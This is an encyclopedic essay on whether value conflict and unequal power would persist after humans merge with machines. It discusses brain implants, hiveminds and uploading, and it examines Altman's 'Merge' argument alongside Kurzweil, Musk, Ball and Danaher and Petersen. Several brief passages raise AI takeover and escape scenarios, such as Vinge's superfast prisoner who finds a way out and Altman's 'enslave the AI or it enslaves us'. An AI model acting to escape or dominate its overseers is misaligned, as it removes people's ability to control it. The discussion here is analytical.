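# Conflicts of value and unequal power after humans merge with machines

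## What merging humans with machines means

A merger of humans with machines is any lasting joining of human minds with machines. The term covers very different arrangements, from a person who asks an AI system for advice dozens of times a day to a mind that has been moved from its brain to a computer. Engineers, novelists and philosophers have written about the prospect for more than sixty years. Most of them ask what merged humans could do, but fewer ask whether merged humans would still disagree about what matters in life and whether some would still hold power over others.

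### Four degrees of merger

The loosest degree of merging is constant reliance on outside AI systems. A person makes decisions with the help of software that runs elsewhere, usually on a company's computers, and connects to it only through eyes, ears and fingers. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, list some familiar forms, such as voice assistants that suggest a restaurant, systems that help doctors reach a diagnosis, and automated financial advisers. Such reliance is already common, but it is less clear whether it should be called a "merger". Erler and Müller distinguish mere tools from enhancements, which change how a person functions. A calculator, for example, gets its owner to the right answer without making her better at arithmetic. The extended mind thesis, a claim in the philosophy of mind, challenges this distinction by holding that a device outside the skull can count as part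 of its user's mind if she relies on it in the right way.

A brain-computer interface is a device that connects the brain to a computer and records from the brain, stimulates it, or both. Invasive interfaces use electrodes that surgeons implant. Non-invasive ones read the brain from outside, for instance through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG), which is less risky but gives a coarser signal. Implanted interfaces are still experimental. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, says it has US approval to start a late-stage trial after work with more than 30 participants, Silverman (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. One participant has used the implant to give orders to Grok, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer, according to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją.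 Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026). This prototype combines the first two degrees in one person.

Some systems fall between the two. In *Homo Cyberneticus*, Rekimoto (2019) describes a device that takes ultrasound images of a silently moving mouth and uses an artificial neural network to turn them into a voice. The user hears the result and adjusts her movements, so her brain and the network learn together, with nothing implanted. Rekimoto proposes the term "human-AI integration" to distinguish this from ordinary interaction with a machine.

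The third degree is linked brains, in which machines connect one brain to another. This exists today only as a laboratory demonstration. In BrainNet, a 2019 experiment that Zohny and Savulescu describe in *When Two Become One*, two people watched a game like Tetris and decided whether to rotate a block. EEG equipment picked up their decisions and sent them over the internet to a third person, who could not see the screen and received them as magnetic stimulation of the visual part of the brain. Zohny and Savulescu judge such devices far from a complete merger of minds. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins whose brains connect at the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, come closer, since each can report what the other's eyes see. But tests cannot show directly whether the twins share experiences or only information.

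A hivemind is a group of minds joined closely enough to form a further agent that itself matters morally. Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* distinguishes a broad sense, in which the members remain agents in their own right, from a narrow one, in which they dissolve into the collective and cannot be recovered as separate beings. The paper treats this as a difference of degree, measured along two axes. Rational unity is the sharing of beliefs, desires, intentions and deliberation. Phenomenological unity is the sharing of experience, such as seeing or feeling the same thing. A long-married couple can have fairly high rational unity but almost no phenomenological unity.

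Uploading means copying a mind into a computer that then runs it, so that the machine replaces the brain rather than assisting it. No one has yet done this with a human mind. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil sketched one way it might work. Billions of robots the size of blood cells would scan the brain from inside its capillaries, and engineers would use that record to rebuild the mind in faster material.

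### From Licklider to Kurzweil

The idea of a partnership between minds and computers is nearly as old as the computer industry. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, J. C. R. Licklider (1960) borrowed the term "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes two unlike organisms living in close union, such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. His case rested partly on a record of his own working hours in 1957, which he admitted was a poor sample. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, by finding data, converting it and plotting graphs. He thought a computer could do all of this work. People would, "at least in the early years", set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results.

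Licklider contrasted this partnership with two others. In older systems, the machine merely extended a human arm or eye. In some newer ones, the people who remained did the jobs that designers had failed to automate, so they served the machine more than it served them. He did not expect symbiosis to last. He conceded that machines would one day do most thinking better alone, and guessed that the partnership would take five years to develop and be used for fifteen, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

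The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took a darker view in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that technology would soon produce intelligence greater than human, and that the old rules of human affairs would then stop applying. He called this point the Singularity and saw four routes to it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He used the term "intelligence amplification" for the human-centred alternative to pure AI, which he thought would probably be easier to achieve. He had hoped it would also be safer, but he wrote that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", because humans are shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, and a mind built from nothing might be kinder. He thought people who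 stayed unaltered could ask for benign treatment at most.

Kurzweil made merger the central event rather than one route among several. The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book, divides the history of the universe into six stages, the fifth of which is the merger of human technology with human intelligence. The brain's knowledge would combine with the speed, capacity and knowledge-sharing of machines until no distinction remained between the two. He dated the Singularity to 2045. His forecast is mostly hopeful, but he concedes that unenhanced humans could not keep up, and that merger would amplify people's power to act on their destructive inclinations along with everything else.

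### Transhumanism and critical posthumanism

Kurzweil belongs to a wider movement, transhumanism, which holds that people should be free to use technology to go far beyond present human capacities. Many of its supporters look forward to posthumans, beings descended from humans but with far greater capacities than anyone alive today. In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) traces the word "transhumanism" to a 1957 essay by the biologist Julian Huxley. Huxley hoped that humanity would transcend itself as a whole, and not just "an individual here in one way, an individual there in another way", through what he called techniques of spiritual development. His essay doesn't mention machines. The later movement grew in California in the 1980s and 1990s around space enthusiasts, computer scientists and people who froze the dead in the hope of reviving them. Farman finds its dominant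 strand libertarian and devoted to free markets. A smaller strand, which he associates with the sociologist James Hughes, wants regulation and social progress along with the technology.

Critical posthumanism, a school in the humanities that questions the idea of "the human", is mostly hostile to transhumanism despite the similar name. Its supporters point out that Europeans who spoke of universal humanity also used the idea to exclude people. They barred women from politics on the ground that women had less reason, and they did not count enslaved and colonised peoples as part of humanity at all. Critical posthumanists see humans as one part of a web of forces and other creatures that humans cannot master. Transhumanists also blur the boundary between people and machines, but some of the analysts Farman cites see their programme as a stronger form of humanism, with the same faith in reason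 and control. Transhumanists therefore tend to ask what people could become in a merged society, while critical posthumanists tend to ask whom its new definition of a person would leave out.

### A town with three kinds of resident

Imagine a town of 10,000 people beside a reservoir. Six thousand of them have brain implants. One company updates the implants' software, repairs their hardware and runs the AI system they connect to. Another thousand people have joined into a shared mind. Their bodies still live in separate houses, but they remember and decide as one, and part of their thinking runs on computers in a warehouse by the water. Nobody knows whether a member could leave and still be the person who joined. The other three thousand have declined both the implants and the shared mind.

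These people quarrel for different reasons. One dry summer, there is too little water to both cool the warehouse and irrigate the farms, most of which belong to people who declined to merge. This is a conflict over a scarce good, which could arise even between parties with identical values and would end with a wet autumn.

Some residents with implants blame the company's spring update for their bad sleep, while others think it is harmless. Everyone involved, including the company, wants safe implants, so the dispute is about the facts, and a well-run trial could settle it.

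A value conflict, in the strict sense, is a clash between ultimate aims that would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. The argument over whether sixteen-year-olds may join the shared mind is an example. The shared mind holds that closeness of thought is the best thing a life can contain, while most of those who declined to join hold that a life of one's own, mistakes and all, is worth more. Both sides could accept every fact about what happens to a sixteen-year-old who joins and still vote against each other, so no trial could settle the argument.

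The fourth source of conflict is within a single person. A schoolteacher with an implant has a daughter in the shared mind. She wants to be as close to her daughter as she once was, but she also wants to keep her own thoughts to herself, and she cannot fully have both. Philosophers disagree about what her dilemma shows. Value pluralism holds that there are many ultimate goods, that some exclude others, and that no single scale ranks them all. If it is true, she may lose something of real worth whichever way she chooses. Value monism holds that all genuine values fit together or reduce to one, which would mean that her dilemma comes from confusion or bad luck.

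Real disputes mix these sources. The water quarrel would soon include a factual argument about how much cooling the warehouse needs, and probably another argument about whether farming deserves protection for its own sake. Merger can also turn a disagreement between two people into a tension within one mind, as would happen if the teacher joined her daughter. Danaher and Petersen do not think such tensions would by themselves break up a hivemind, since individual people live with them too. Something similar has been seen in patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons have disconnected. Zohny and Savulescu recount the case of a boy whose hemispheres were questioned separately about his future. The left answered that it wanted to be a draftsman, and the right a racing driver. Depending on how one counts minds, this was either one undecided boy or two minds that disagreed. In the town, whether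 a quarrel is private or political would depend on the same question.

### Four kinds of unequal power

The town also has at least four kinds of power asymmetry, which are lasting differences in what parties can do to one another or withhold from one another.

Greater ability is the most obvious source of unequal power. Residents with memory implants can recall every bylaw during a council meeting, and they get most of the jobs that reward a quick memory. This gap matters even if nobody intends harm, because people who declined the implants keep losing arguments and doing worse in job interviews.

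The company has a different kind of power, because it controls a device that other people's thinking depends on. Erler and Müller warn that the maker of an AI adviser could program it to steer users toward the maker's own interests, and that an outsider could hijack a brain-computer interface. The town's company may never do anything like this, but even then the implanted residents are subject to its unchecked power to interfere, which political philosophers call domination. These residents therefore have more power than those who declined the implant when they argue before the council, but less when they deal with the company.

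Any mind that runs partly on computers gains speed and the ability to make copies. Kurzweil estimates that electronic signals travel about three million times as fast as signals in the brain. Vinge argues that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his captors would have years of his own time to plan, and would find a way out. The shared mind has these advantages only to a modest degree. It can read a 400-page water plan over breakfast and send copies of the same spokesman to five committees on one evening. An uploaded resident, if the town ever had one, could work much faster and make far more copies.

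The last issue is moral or legal standing, which determines who counts and for how much. Should the shared mind have one vote or a thousand? A hivemind in Danaher and Petersen's narrow sense would have moral value, while its members would have none of their own. If the shared mind is one, a single vote might be the consistent answer, and the thousand members would have given up their standing by joining. Some implanted residents propose that only people who can follow the technical papers should vote on the water plan. That would turn a difference in ability into a difference in rights, much like the appeals to reason that men used to keep women out of politics.

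### Two questions and five positions

Whether value conflict persists after humans merge with machines depends largely on convergence, the coming together of different people's values as they reflect, learn or acquire enhanced minds. People whose values did not converge might still reach a modus vivendi, a settlement under which parties live in peace without agreeing on values. Unequal power may also persist, and its limiting case is the singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top and no rival able to challenge it. A singleton would end the contest for supreme power but would not necessarily treat everyone beneath it as equals.

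Writers on the subject have taken five main positions.

- Merging ends the rivalry between humans and AI, since two parties that have become one no longer compete, a view that Sam Altman of OpenAI put forward in a 2017 essay.
- Joined minds would stop conflicting, because people who share thoughts and experiences closely enough would have no separate interests left to fight over.
- Conflict would continue, but free choice about enhancement, together with fair access to it, can contain it.
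- Merging would create a ranked society, in which those with the best enhancements, or those who control them, stand permanently above the rest.
- No merger can make all values compatible, because some ultimate goods exclude others however capable the minds that pursue them.

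## The view that merging ends the rivalry between humans and AI

The best-known case for merging as a protection against AI is *The Merge*, a short 2017 blog post by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. His reasoning is roughly as follows.

1. Unless humanity destroys itself first, someone will build AI that is smarter than people.
2. Humans and that AI will be like two species that both want to be dominant "on the planet and beyond".
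3. Only one species can be dominant.
4. Two species that want something only one of them can have will come into conflict.
5. If humans and AI merge, they can be one team whose members care about one another's well-being.
6. A merge is therefore "probably our best-case scenario".

Altman gives no reason in the post to think an AI would want dominance, so step 2 is an assumption. Step 5 is weaker than it looks because he writes that everyone *should want* a team like this, which doesn't show that a merge would produce one.

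Sam Altman guesses that if humans don't merge with machines, they will be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.) He defines merging loosely, to include anything from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot, and thinks that phones, social media and search engines had already begun it. He was blunter a year earlier, in a 2016 interview that the philosopher Émile Torres quotes in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*. He said then that any future without a merge would bring conflict, in which "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us".

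Altman's later remarks are milder. In June 2025, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the merge happens slowly", and that some people would "plug in" while many would live much as before. He also wrote that developers should first solve alignment, getting AI systems to act on what people collectively want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. In January 2026 he helped launch Merge Labs, a brain-interface company that wants to combine biological and artificial intelligence. According to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026), the company thinks about that goal "in decades rather than years".

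In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve "and as human capabilities grow". The statement never mentions a merge. In 2017 Altman thought the process probably could not be stopped, so people had to join it. The newer proposal would hold AI back until people can keep control of it. Merging could still be one way human capabilities grow, but it is no longer the only alternative to conflict.

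### Musk, Kurzweil and Ball

Elon Musk argues that anything that speeds up human communication would improve the alignment of people and machines. In a September 2026 interview, which 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026) summarises, he said that people put out at most about 100 bits of information a second, while computers exchange a trillion. On those figures, a person would need more than 300 years to send what one computer sends another in a second. In his view, even a friendly AI would find dealing with people like talking to a tree. The argument has some force even if one doubts the exact numbers, because an assistant can serve only the wishes it knows about, and people can't check work that arrives far faster than they can read it.

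凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026) reports that Musk admits present devices are nowhere near the link he has in mind. Noland Arbaugh, who in 2024 became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, has electrodes in the part of his brain that controls movement. Ashlee Vance explains in *The Merge*, a magazine profile with the same title as Altman's post, that the electrodes let him move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. That is a great deal for a man paralysed from the neck down, but it's still a way of operating a computer.

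Ray Kurzweil goes further and denies that there will be two species. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that advanced AI would be embedded in human bodies, brains and institutions, and would reflect human values because it would be us. He expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and the full merger to follow around 2045. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept to those dates and predicted that in the 2030s tiny robots would connect the outer layers of the brain to computers in the cloud. He likens this to the growth of the neocortex in our ancestors, which added new layers of thought to the old ones. If AI arrived in the same way, as part of each person's mind, it would no more be a separate rival than the neocortex is.

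Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, made a more cautious case in early 2024 in *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant, then the equivalent of a ten-person company, then a company of a thousand, and he expects people to struggle to keep control of a world with so many of these systems. To stop the growth, governments would have to police software that anyone can copy for free, or seize or destroy the world's data centres. Ball doubts that they will, so he thinks people may have to fuse with their machines much faster than before.

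Ball's model for merging is writing, which changed how people think without any surgery. Long chains of reasoning must have been very hard to build before people could write their thoughts down. He pictures something like earbuds that read brain signals, with AI extracting meaning from the crude recording. The machines would gain too, since they could draw on tacit knowledge, which people use but can't put into words. Ball concedes that nobody knows whether any of this would let humans keep pace. He claims only that humans may lose their primacy if they don't try, which is harder to refute than Altman's claim because it is much more modest.

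### One species is not one team

Every war so far has been fought within a single species. In civil wars, the two sides have often shared a language, a religion and even families. Altman and Musk co-founded OpenAI and now back competing brain-interface companies. Belonging to the same species doesn't make people care about everyone else's well-being, so step 5 needs a further reason to think that merged people would.

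Altman's defenders could reply that he never promised an end to all quarrels. Human rivals are roughly equal in intelligence, so the losers of a war usually survive and often recover. Losers might not survive a conflict with a mind far more intelligent than any human's, and merging would replace that conflict with the kind humans already have with each other. This reply is sensible, but it changes the argument, because people's safety now depends on being roughly equal to their opponents. A merger protects them only if it produces that equality.

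Merging might instead create a rivalry between people who merge and people who don't. Altman expects that many people won't merge. The two groups would then have very different abilities, and his premise about two species that both want to be dominant would apply to them as well. Ball thinks those who merge are likely to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so", and that governments will have to protect people who opt out because markets won't.

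Even if everyone merged on equal terms, they could not all be dominant. Dominance is a position, like first place in a race, and by step 3 there is only one. In the town beside the reservoir, all 10,000 residents could take the same implant and read the whole water plan in a minute. In a dry summer they would still disagree about who gets the water, and only one side could make the final decision. The Common Reader's *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World* reports that when the broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked Altman about the power he might come to hold, Altman said he used to worry about concentrated power but now expects "a huge upleveling of people". Such a change could make everyone healthier and richer, which would remove many reasons to fight, but it can't move everyone up the ranking. Ball quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of American democracy, who argued that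 the equality that lets every citizen form vast hopes also leaves each one weak.

Altman still worries about contests between humans. In OpenAI's April 2026 statement of principles, quoted in TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct*, he wrote that power could end up with a handful of companies that control superintelligence or be spread among people. A singleton would settle the contest, and a hivemind might too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) warns that merging could produce a hivemind, with persons fusing until there are fewer of them. But neither outcome follows just from connecting people to AI.

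### Who sets the aims of the combined being?

Steps 2 to 4 describe a clash of aims, so the effect of merging depends on the aims the AI had beforehand. An AI with no aims of its own, like a very good calculator, was never a rival, so joining it to a person ends no rivalry. An AI whose aims already fit human ones isn't a rival either, because alignment has already prevented the conflict. If the AI's aims conflict with human ones, merging moves the conflict inside a single being, where the part with more influence will tend to win.

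Merging can also help when an AI is disposed to serve its user but misunderstands her. This is where Musk's argument is strongest. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, imagines a headband that turns thoughts into text. Its wearer looks at a chart, is confused by the labels, and finds that an AI agent has already started to fix them. Bashkansky predicts that AI, which today can seem like a brilliant coworker the user is desperate to keep up with, will come to feel like an extension of the user. A link like this could remove many misunderstandings, but it would help little if the AI understood its user perfectly and had different goals.

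A fast link also carries influence in both directions. Altman's examples of the early merge are phones that "control us", feeds that determine how people feel and search engines that decide what they think. He writes that the algorithms behind them optimise for whatever their creators tell them to. In 2025 he called social media feeds a case of misaligned AI because they exploit people's short-term impulses against their long-term preferences. If these are the first years of the merge, it has so far brought in a third party, the company that chooses what the algorithms optimise for. Users could in principle choose this themselves. But Altman puts work on alignment first, which suggests that he doesn't expect merging to achieve it.

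### The slow part of a fast mind

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that brain implants would make healthy people much more intelligent. The eye already sends the brain close to ten million bits a second. He argued that thought is limited by how fast the brain can make sense of what it receives, so a faster connection would help little unless engineers also upgraded the brain itself. Musk's figure of 100 bits concerns output, but a similar difficulty arises there, since a person has to form a thought before any device can send it.

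Most of a merged being's thinking would happen in the machine, which would spend much of its time waiting for the brain. Anyone in a competitive business or an army would have a reason to let the machine proceed without the brain. Licklider did not expect his partnership of people and computers to last either.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, puts a version of this limit into a simple model. Let Φ be the processing capacity of a natural brain. An interface can add any amount of machine capacity to it, but Kitamura assumes that the processing which makes a decision truly the user's own must take place in her brain. The flow of information between brain and machine, I, can't exceed what the brain can handle, so I ≤ Φ. If her capacity for authentic consent is a function g that rises with both, then

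g(Φ, I) ≤ g(Φ, Φ),

and the right-hand side stays fixed however powerful the machine becomes. Kitamura also assumes that AI ability grows exponentially, so it eventually passes anyone who relies on an interface alone. On that assumption, improvements on the human side buy only time. If AI ability doubled every year, making people a thousand times more capable would keep them level for about ten extra years.

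The model's conclusions are derived from its assumptions, without any measurements. Someone who accepts the extended mind thesis could reject the main assumption and count the machine's processing as the user's own. Ball suggests another reply when he compares each future person to the chief executive of a huge organisation. Executives think no faster than their staff but stay in charge because they choose the goals. However, they can also rely on contracts, courts and the power to dismiss people, and Ball expects AI systems to interact in ways we may not understand in detail. A slow brain could stay in charge of a fast machine, but it would need some means of control other than speed.

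Kitamura's solution is to enlarge the biological part with brain organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. This would raise the limit on consent, but in the model it also creates a risk to the user's identity that grows with the size of the organoid.

### Would the person survive?

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider asks whether a person who merges with AI would still be the same person. A woman might replace parts of her brain with chips, one after another, to keep up with AI. If a person's survival depends on her living brain, then at some point in the series the woman dies, and something with her memories carries on in her place. Schneider adds that nobody knows whether chips can support consciousness at all, so the procedure the woman pays for might kill her.

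Kurzweil's answer is that a person is a pattern of information, which can survive a change of material. The body replaces much of its own matter over the years, and we still consider it the same person. Schneider objects that a machine could run two copies of the same pattern, and they can't both be the original person. Radical enhancement would also change the pattern itself. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that strict identity matters less than people suppose, and that a successor with enough of one's memories and character may be about as good as survival. His view offers some comfort if most of the memories and character carry over, but less if keeping pace with a rapidly improving AI means changing nearly all of them.

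Philosophers haven't settled whether a person would survive merging with a machine, but the question hardly arises for milder mergers. Nobody thinks that Arbaugh died when he received his implant. However, milder mergers leave the AI as a separate system that could still become a rival, which is a problem for the safety argument. The mergers that might turn the two parties into one, such as Kurzweil's, are also the ones that the human might not survive.

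Émile Torres raises the same worry about the species. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), Torres accepts that people have long joined themselves to their tools, from stone scrapers to pacemakers, but says uploading would produce bodiless minds that never aged and could swap memories at will. Torres regards these minds as a new species that would replace ours, and argues in the earlier essay that Altman is asking humanity to avoid extinction by going extinct. Torres also expects the billionaires who own the computers to keep everyone else out.

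Torres reads "one team" as a plan for uploading, arguing that an AI can't become a biological human. Altman's post allows for much milder arrangements, but Torres has some basis for the reading. Altman said in the 2016 interview that he would "love" to have his brain uploaded, and he later signed up with a company that hopes to make this possible after death. The claim that Altman himself predicts slavery for people who don't merge is less fair. His remark was about a world with no merge, in which humans and AI face each other as two camps, and he did not mention a minority that stays out. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities that replace them.

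A transhumanist could also answer that a change of species harms nobody if every person chooses it and survives it. That seems right, but it assumes that people would survive the change, which Schneider doubts, and that everyone could choose freely. Torres quotes Kurzweil saying that people who decline to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". If Kurzweil is right, people would not have much of a free choice about upgrading.

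### When merging would remove a conflict

If a machine is joined to one woman so closely that it can't act on anything she would reject and can't carry on without her, it has nothing to gain at her expense, and she and that machine are no longer rivals. Altman's argument establishes this much, provided that she survives the merger, that no company or intruder can reset the machine's aims, and that she keeps real influence over what they do together even though her brain is slower.

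The result applies only to AI that has merged with humans. Companies and governments could still build systems with no human part, and a brain's slowness wouldn't delay those systems. If the rivalry in step 2 is real, it would continue between them and the merged humans. Merging would end the rivalry with AI as a whole only if every powerful system merged, or if something held back those that didn't. The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026 are one attempt to hold such systems back, and people might need those limits whether or not they merge.

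## The view that joined minds would stop conflicting

People can also merge with one another. If two people shared every thought, neither could misunderstand the other, and if they also shared every desire, they would have nothing to quarrel about. The philosophers Danaher and Petersen offer the most detailed defence of such minds, arguing that a hivemind society is one of several futures people could reasonably want. They do not claim that it would end conflict. That claim also assumes that whatever still divides the members would fade as they grew closer.

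Danaher and Petersen imagine a collective that crosses the universe absorbing other cultures. It resembles the Borg, the villains of *Star Trek*, except that it asks permission, so each human can join or decline. The story represents a choice that would really be more gradual. They think people are already drifting towards hiveminds through the phones and software that coordinate families and companies, and that technology will sooner or later make complete hiveminds possible.

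### Shared feelings and shared aims

Rational unity, one of Danaher and Petersen's two axes, removes clashes of aims directly, because members who want the same thing and reason as one have no opposing plans. The other axis, phenomenological unity (shared experience), works less directly. Someone who feels her neighbour's headache has a new reason to turn the music down, but she may still want to hear it.

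Shared experience can even create conflicts. Zohny and Savulescu report that Krista Hogan, one of the conjoined twins with linked brains, reacts when her sister Tatiana eats foods that Krista dislikes. Most sisters can eat different foods without affecting each other, but Tatiana's choice of food can also affect Krista.

How unified a group is depends on how much its members share and for how long. Danaher and Petersen think it is often implausible to call a whole nation one agent because its citizens disagree so much. But they expect sensors and networks to let larger groups stay unified for longer.

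The claim that joined minds would stop conflicting is most plausible for narrow hiveminds, where it is nearly true by definition because the members no longer exist as separate individuals who could disagree. Members of a broad hivemind still can. The claim is also much less certain for the partial mergers that would come first.

### The argument from openness

Before arguing that a hivemind would be good, Danaher and Petersen argue that people should be willing to consider it. Moral norms have varied enormously across time and cultures. A white man in Europe in the late 1700s would probably have endorsed slavery and thought that women should not have the same legal rights as men. People today should therefore accept that some of their own norms may be wrong, including the belief that individuals matter most, and be willing to experiment with others.

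The philosopher Tim Christie has argued that a Borg-like society would differ from ours so much that its morality is hard to imagine. If so, nobody today could judge whether it was desirable. Danaher and Petersen reply that people could reach such a society through small changes. A button on the skull might let a woman silently tell her husband that she needs to leave a party. A later version might let a grandmother watch a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes, and a still later one might transmit emotions. People could judge each change by the standards they held at the time, even if the final society was very different from the one they started in. Individualism is also fairly recent and local. Early Greek societies gave priority to the family and the state, and several Buddhist traditions deny that there is a lasting self.

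The argument shows that individualism might be wrong, but by the same reasoning, any view that replaced it might be wrong too. The historical examples also fit individualism rather well, since abolishing slavery and extending women's rights gave individuals a standing that others had denied them. Zohny and Savulescu point out that if merging changes what a person counts as good, it becomes unclear how she could rationally choose it beforehand. Merging in small steps doesn't remove this difficulty, because someone who approves of every step may approve of the last one only because the earlier steps changed her standards.

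### Intimacy, achievement, impartiality and meaning

Danaher and Petersen set a modest test for whether a hivemind is desirable. The hivemind must bring some recognised goods and make up for what people lose, much as parenthood can be worth some loss of success at work. They name four goods.

The first argument for joining minds is intimacy. People value being close to each other, but even lovers can't get past the barrier between two minds, and sharing experience would lower it. Critics could object that intimacy needs two separate people. Danaher and Petersen answer that members of a broad hivemind would keep some separateness, and that nothing in the idea of intimacy rules out merging completely. Their answer works better for the broad kind than for the narrow one, because a woman who wants her husband to understand her also wants him to go on existing. Danaher defended merging again in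 a 2021 exchange with the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who opposed it. Closeness could remove many misunderstandings, but it would also take away some privacy, which many people value for its own sake.

Another possible benefit is a greater power to solve problems. Danaher and Petersen write that a human with no training would do worse in the wild than a chimpanzee, and that people survive because they inherit tools and techniques from others. Research now takes large teams, and some scientific papers contain more than any one contributor understands. Closer unity could help such teams. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) give the example of an economist who joins his mind to a physicist's. The two might notice a link between their fields that neither would have thought to ask about, because seeing it takes deep knowledge of both.

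Sotala and Valpola argue that joining minds could reduce free-riding. In a large group, each member benefits from the others' work whether or not she does her share, so she has a reason to do less, even if she likes the group's goal. If joining minds made each member's desires the same as the group's, nobody would gain by shirking. Members could also check that the others were fully committed, where people today have to rely on promises and contracts. This is probably the best reason to think that joined minds would conflict less, because free-riding causes trouble even among people who understand each other perfectly. Their argument, though, is about minds that already share a goal and want to pursue it better. Joining would make their cooperation more reliable, but it wouldn't give a common goal to people who had none.

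Danaher and Petersen's case for impartiality draws on Derek Parfit, who held that a person's identity over time is only a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and other mental states. Parfit wrote that when he stopped believing in a deeper self, the walls of his "glass tunnel" disappeared and he felt closer to other people. On this view, selfishness rests partly on a mistake, and people who experienced themselves as parts of one mind would stop making it. Danaher and Petersen qualify the argument by granting that individualism also supports virtues such as courage, charity and a sense of responsibility.

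In *Merging Minds* (2023), Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues find it unclear how a collective mind would make people more impartial, and note that such a mind could itself be partial. The thousand members of the shared mind in the town by the reservoir might care equally about one another and not at all about the farmers. Families often behave this way on a smaller scale. Merging would produce full impartiality only if everyone belonged to the same mind, which is the ideal Danaher and Petersen describe.

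The argument from meaning is the least relevant to conflict. According to the main secular theories, a life has meaning if it contains satisfaction, achieves something of objective value, or both. Danaher and Petersen, following the philosopher Baptiste Le Bihan, argue that none of these theories requires the achiever to be a single separate person. They also cite Robert Nozick, who thought that people find meaning by going beyond their limits and joining something larger. A collective could also outlive its members, as companies outlive their founders.

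### Can people give up being individuals?

Danaher and Petersen take three objections seriously. One is that people can't easily stop being individuals. Christine Korsgaard argues that the unity of a person is a practical matter. A person has many motives, but one body can only do one thing at a time, so the person has to settle on a single plan. Nations and tribes can sometimes act as agents too, but she thinks the single human body is currently the basic kind. Christie adds that humans are biologically separate organisms and don't form a superorganism as bees do.

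Danaher and Petersen make four replies.

- Human culture already works somewhat like a hive, since many people contribute to results that none of them fully grasps.
- Some people feel little attachment to a lasting self. The philosopher Galen Strawson describes himself as a series of short-lived selves that happen to share a body.
- Korsgaard and Christie both limit their claims to present technology, so machines that linked bodies could change the facts they rely on.
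- A hivemind could count as a new and larger individual, in which case people would keep much of what they value about individuality.

The third reply seems right, but Korsgaard's argument still matters after people merge. If a person has to settle conflicts between motives because they share a body, the members of a hivemind will have to settle their conflicts for the same reason once the hivemind has to act. And if hiveminds are large individuals, as in the fourth reply, two of them could quarrel just as two people can.

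One historical objection is that communist and nationalist regimes put the group above the individual and caused misery on a huge scale. Danaher and Petersen answer that communists wanted to end capitalism and nationalists wanted an ethnically pure state, and neither was trying to build a group mind. They add that both were willing to sacrifice people for a utopia and lacked the technology for real unity. This answers part of the objection, but rulers who claimed to speak for the whole people could treat dissent as sabotage. A hivemind's spokesman could do so even more easily, because outsiders would expect him to speak for everyone.

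### Consent to a change of mind

The remaining objections concern consent, which Danaher and Petersen insist on. Some critics might say that consent makes no sense once individuals no longer matter. Danaher and Petersen reply that individuals do matter in today's world, so its rules should govern the move to another one. Other critics might say that joining a hivemind is like agreeing to become a slave, which nobody can validly do. Danaher and Petersen reply that a slave remains a person and knows that she isn't free, and that a member who keeps enough of herself to be in that position should be allowed to leave. They think a member who dissolves completely is more like someone who chooses euthanasia, and that anyone who thinks people can consent to their own deaths should think they can consent to this too. They advise people to try moderate forms of hivemind first.

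A member who can still leave but no longer wants to falls between the two cases. Zohny and Savulescu discuss a similar medical case, in which a woman with Parkinson's disease asks in advance that any treatment preserve her personality. Electrical stimulation deep in her brain relieves her tremor but makes her more impulsive and changes her interests. When her doctors offer to reverse these changes, she refuses because she likes her new life. Someone joining a hivemind could likewise leave instructions to disconnect her if her core values changed, then ask everyone to ignore those instructions after the change. Zohny and Savulescu don't think advance instructions settle such cases.

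If the schoolteacher in the town joined her daughter's shared mind and then praised it, her praise would be weak evidence that she had chosen well, because joining might have changed her judgment. A right to leave protects members only if they can still judge whether to use it.

People may also be formally free to refuse a merger but under pressure to accept it. Sotala and Valpola ask whether governments should restrict merging if people who are willing to merge get a large advantage in the labour market, since everyone else might then have to merge to earn a living. They also ask whether forcing a mind to merge would be murder, and they leave both questions open.

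### What brain-to-brain experiments have shared

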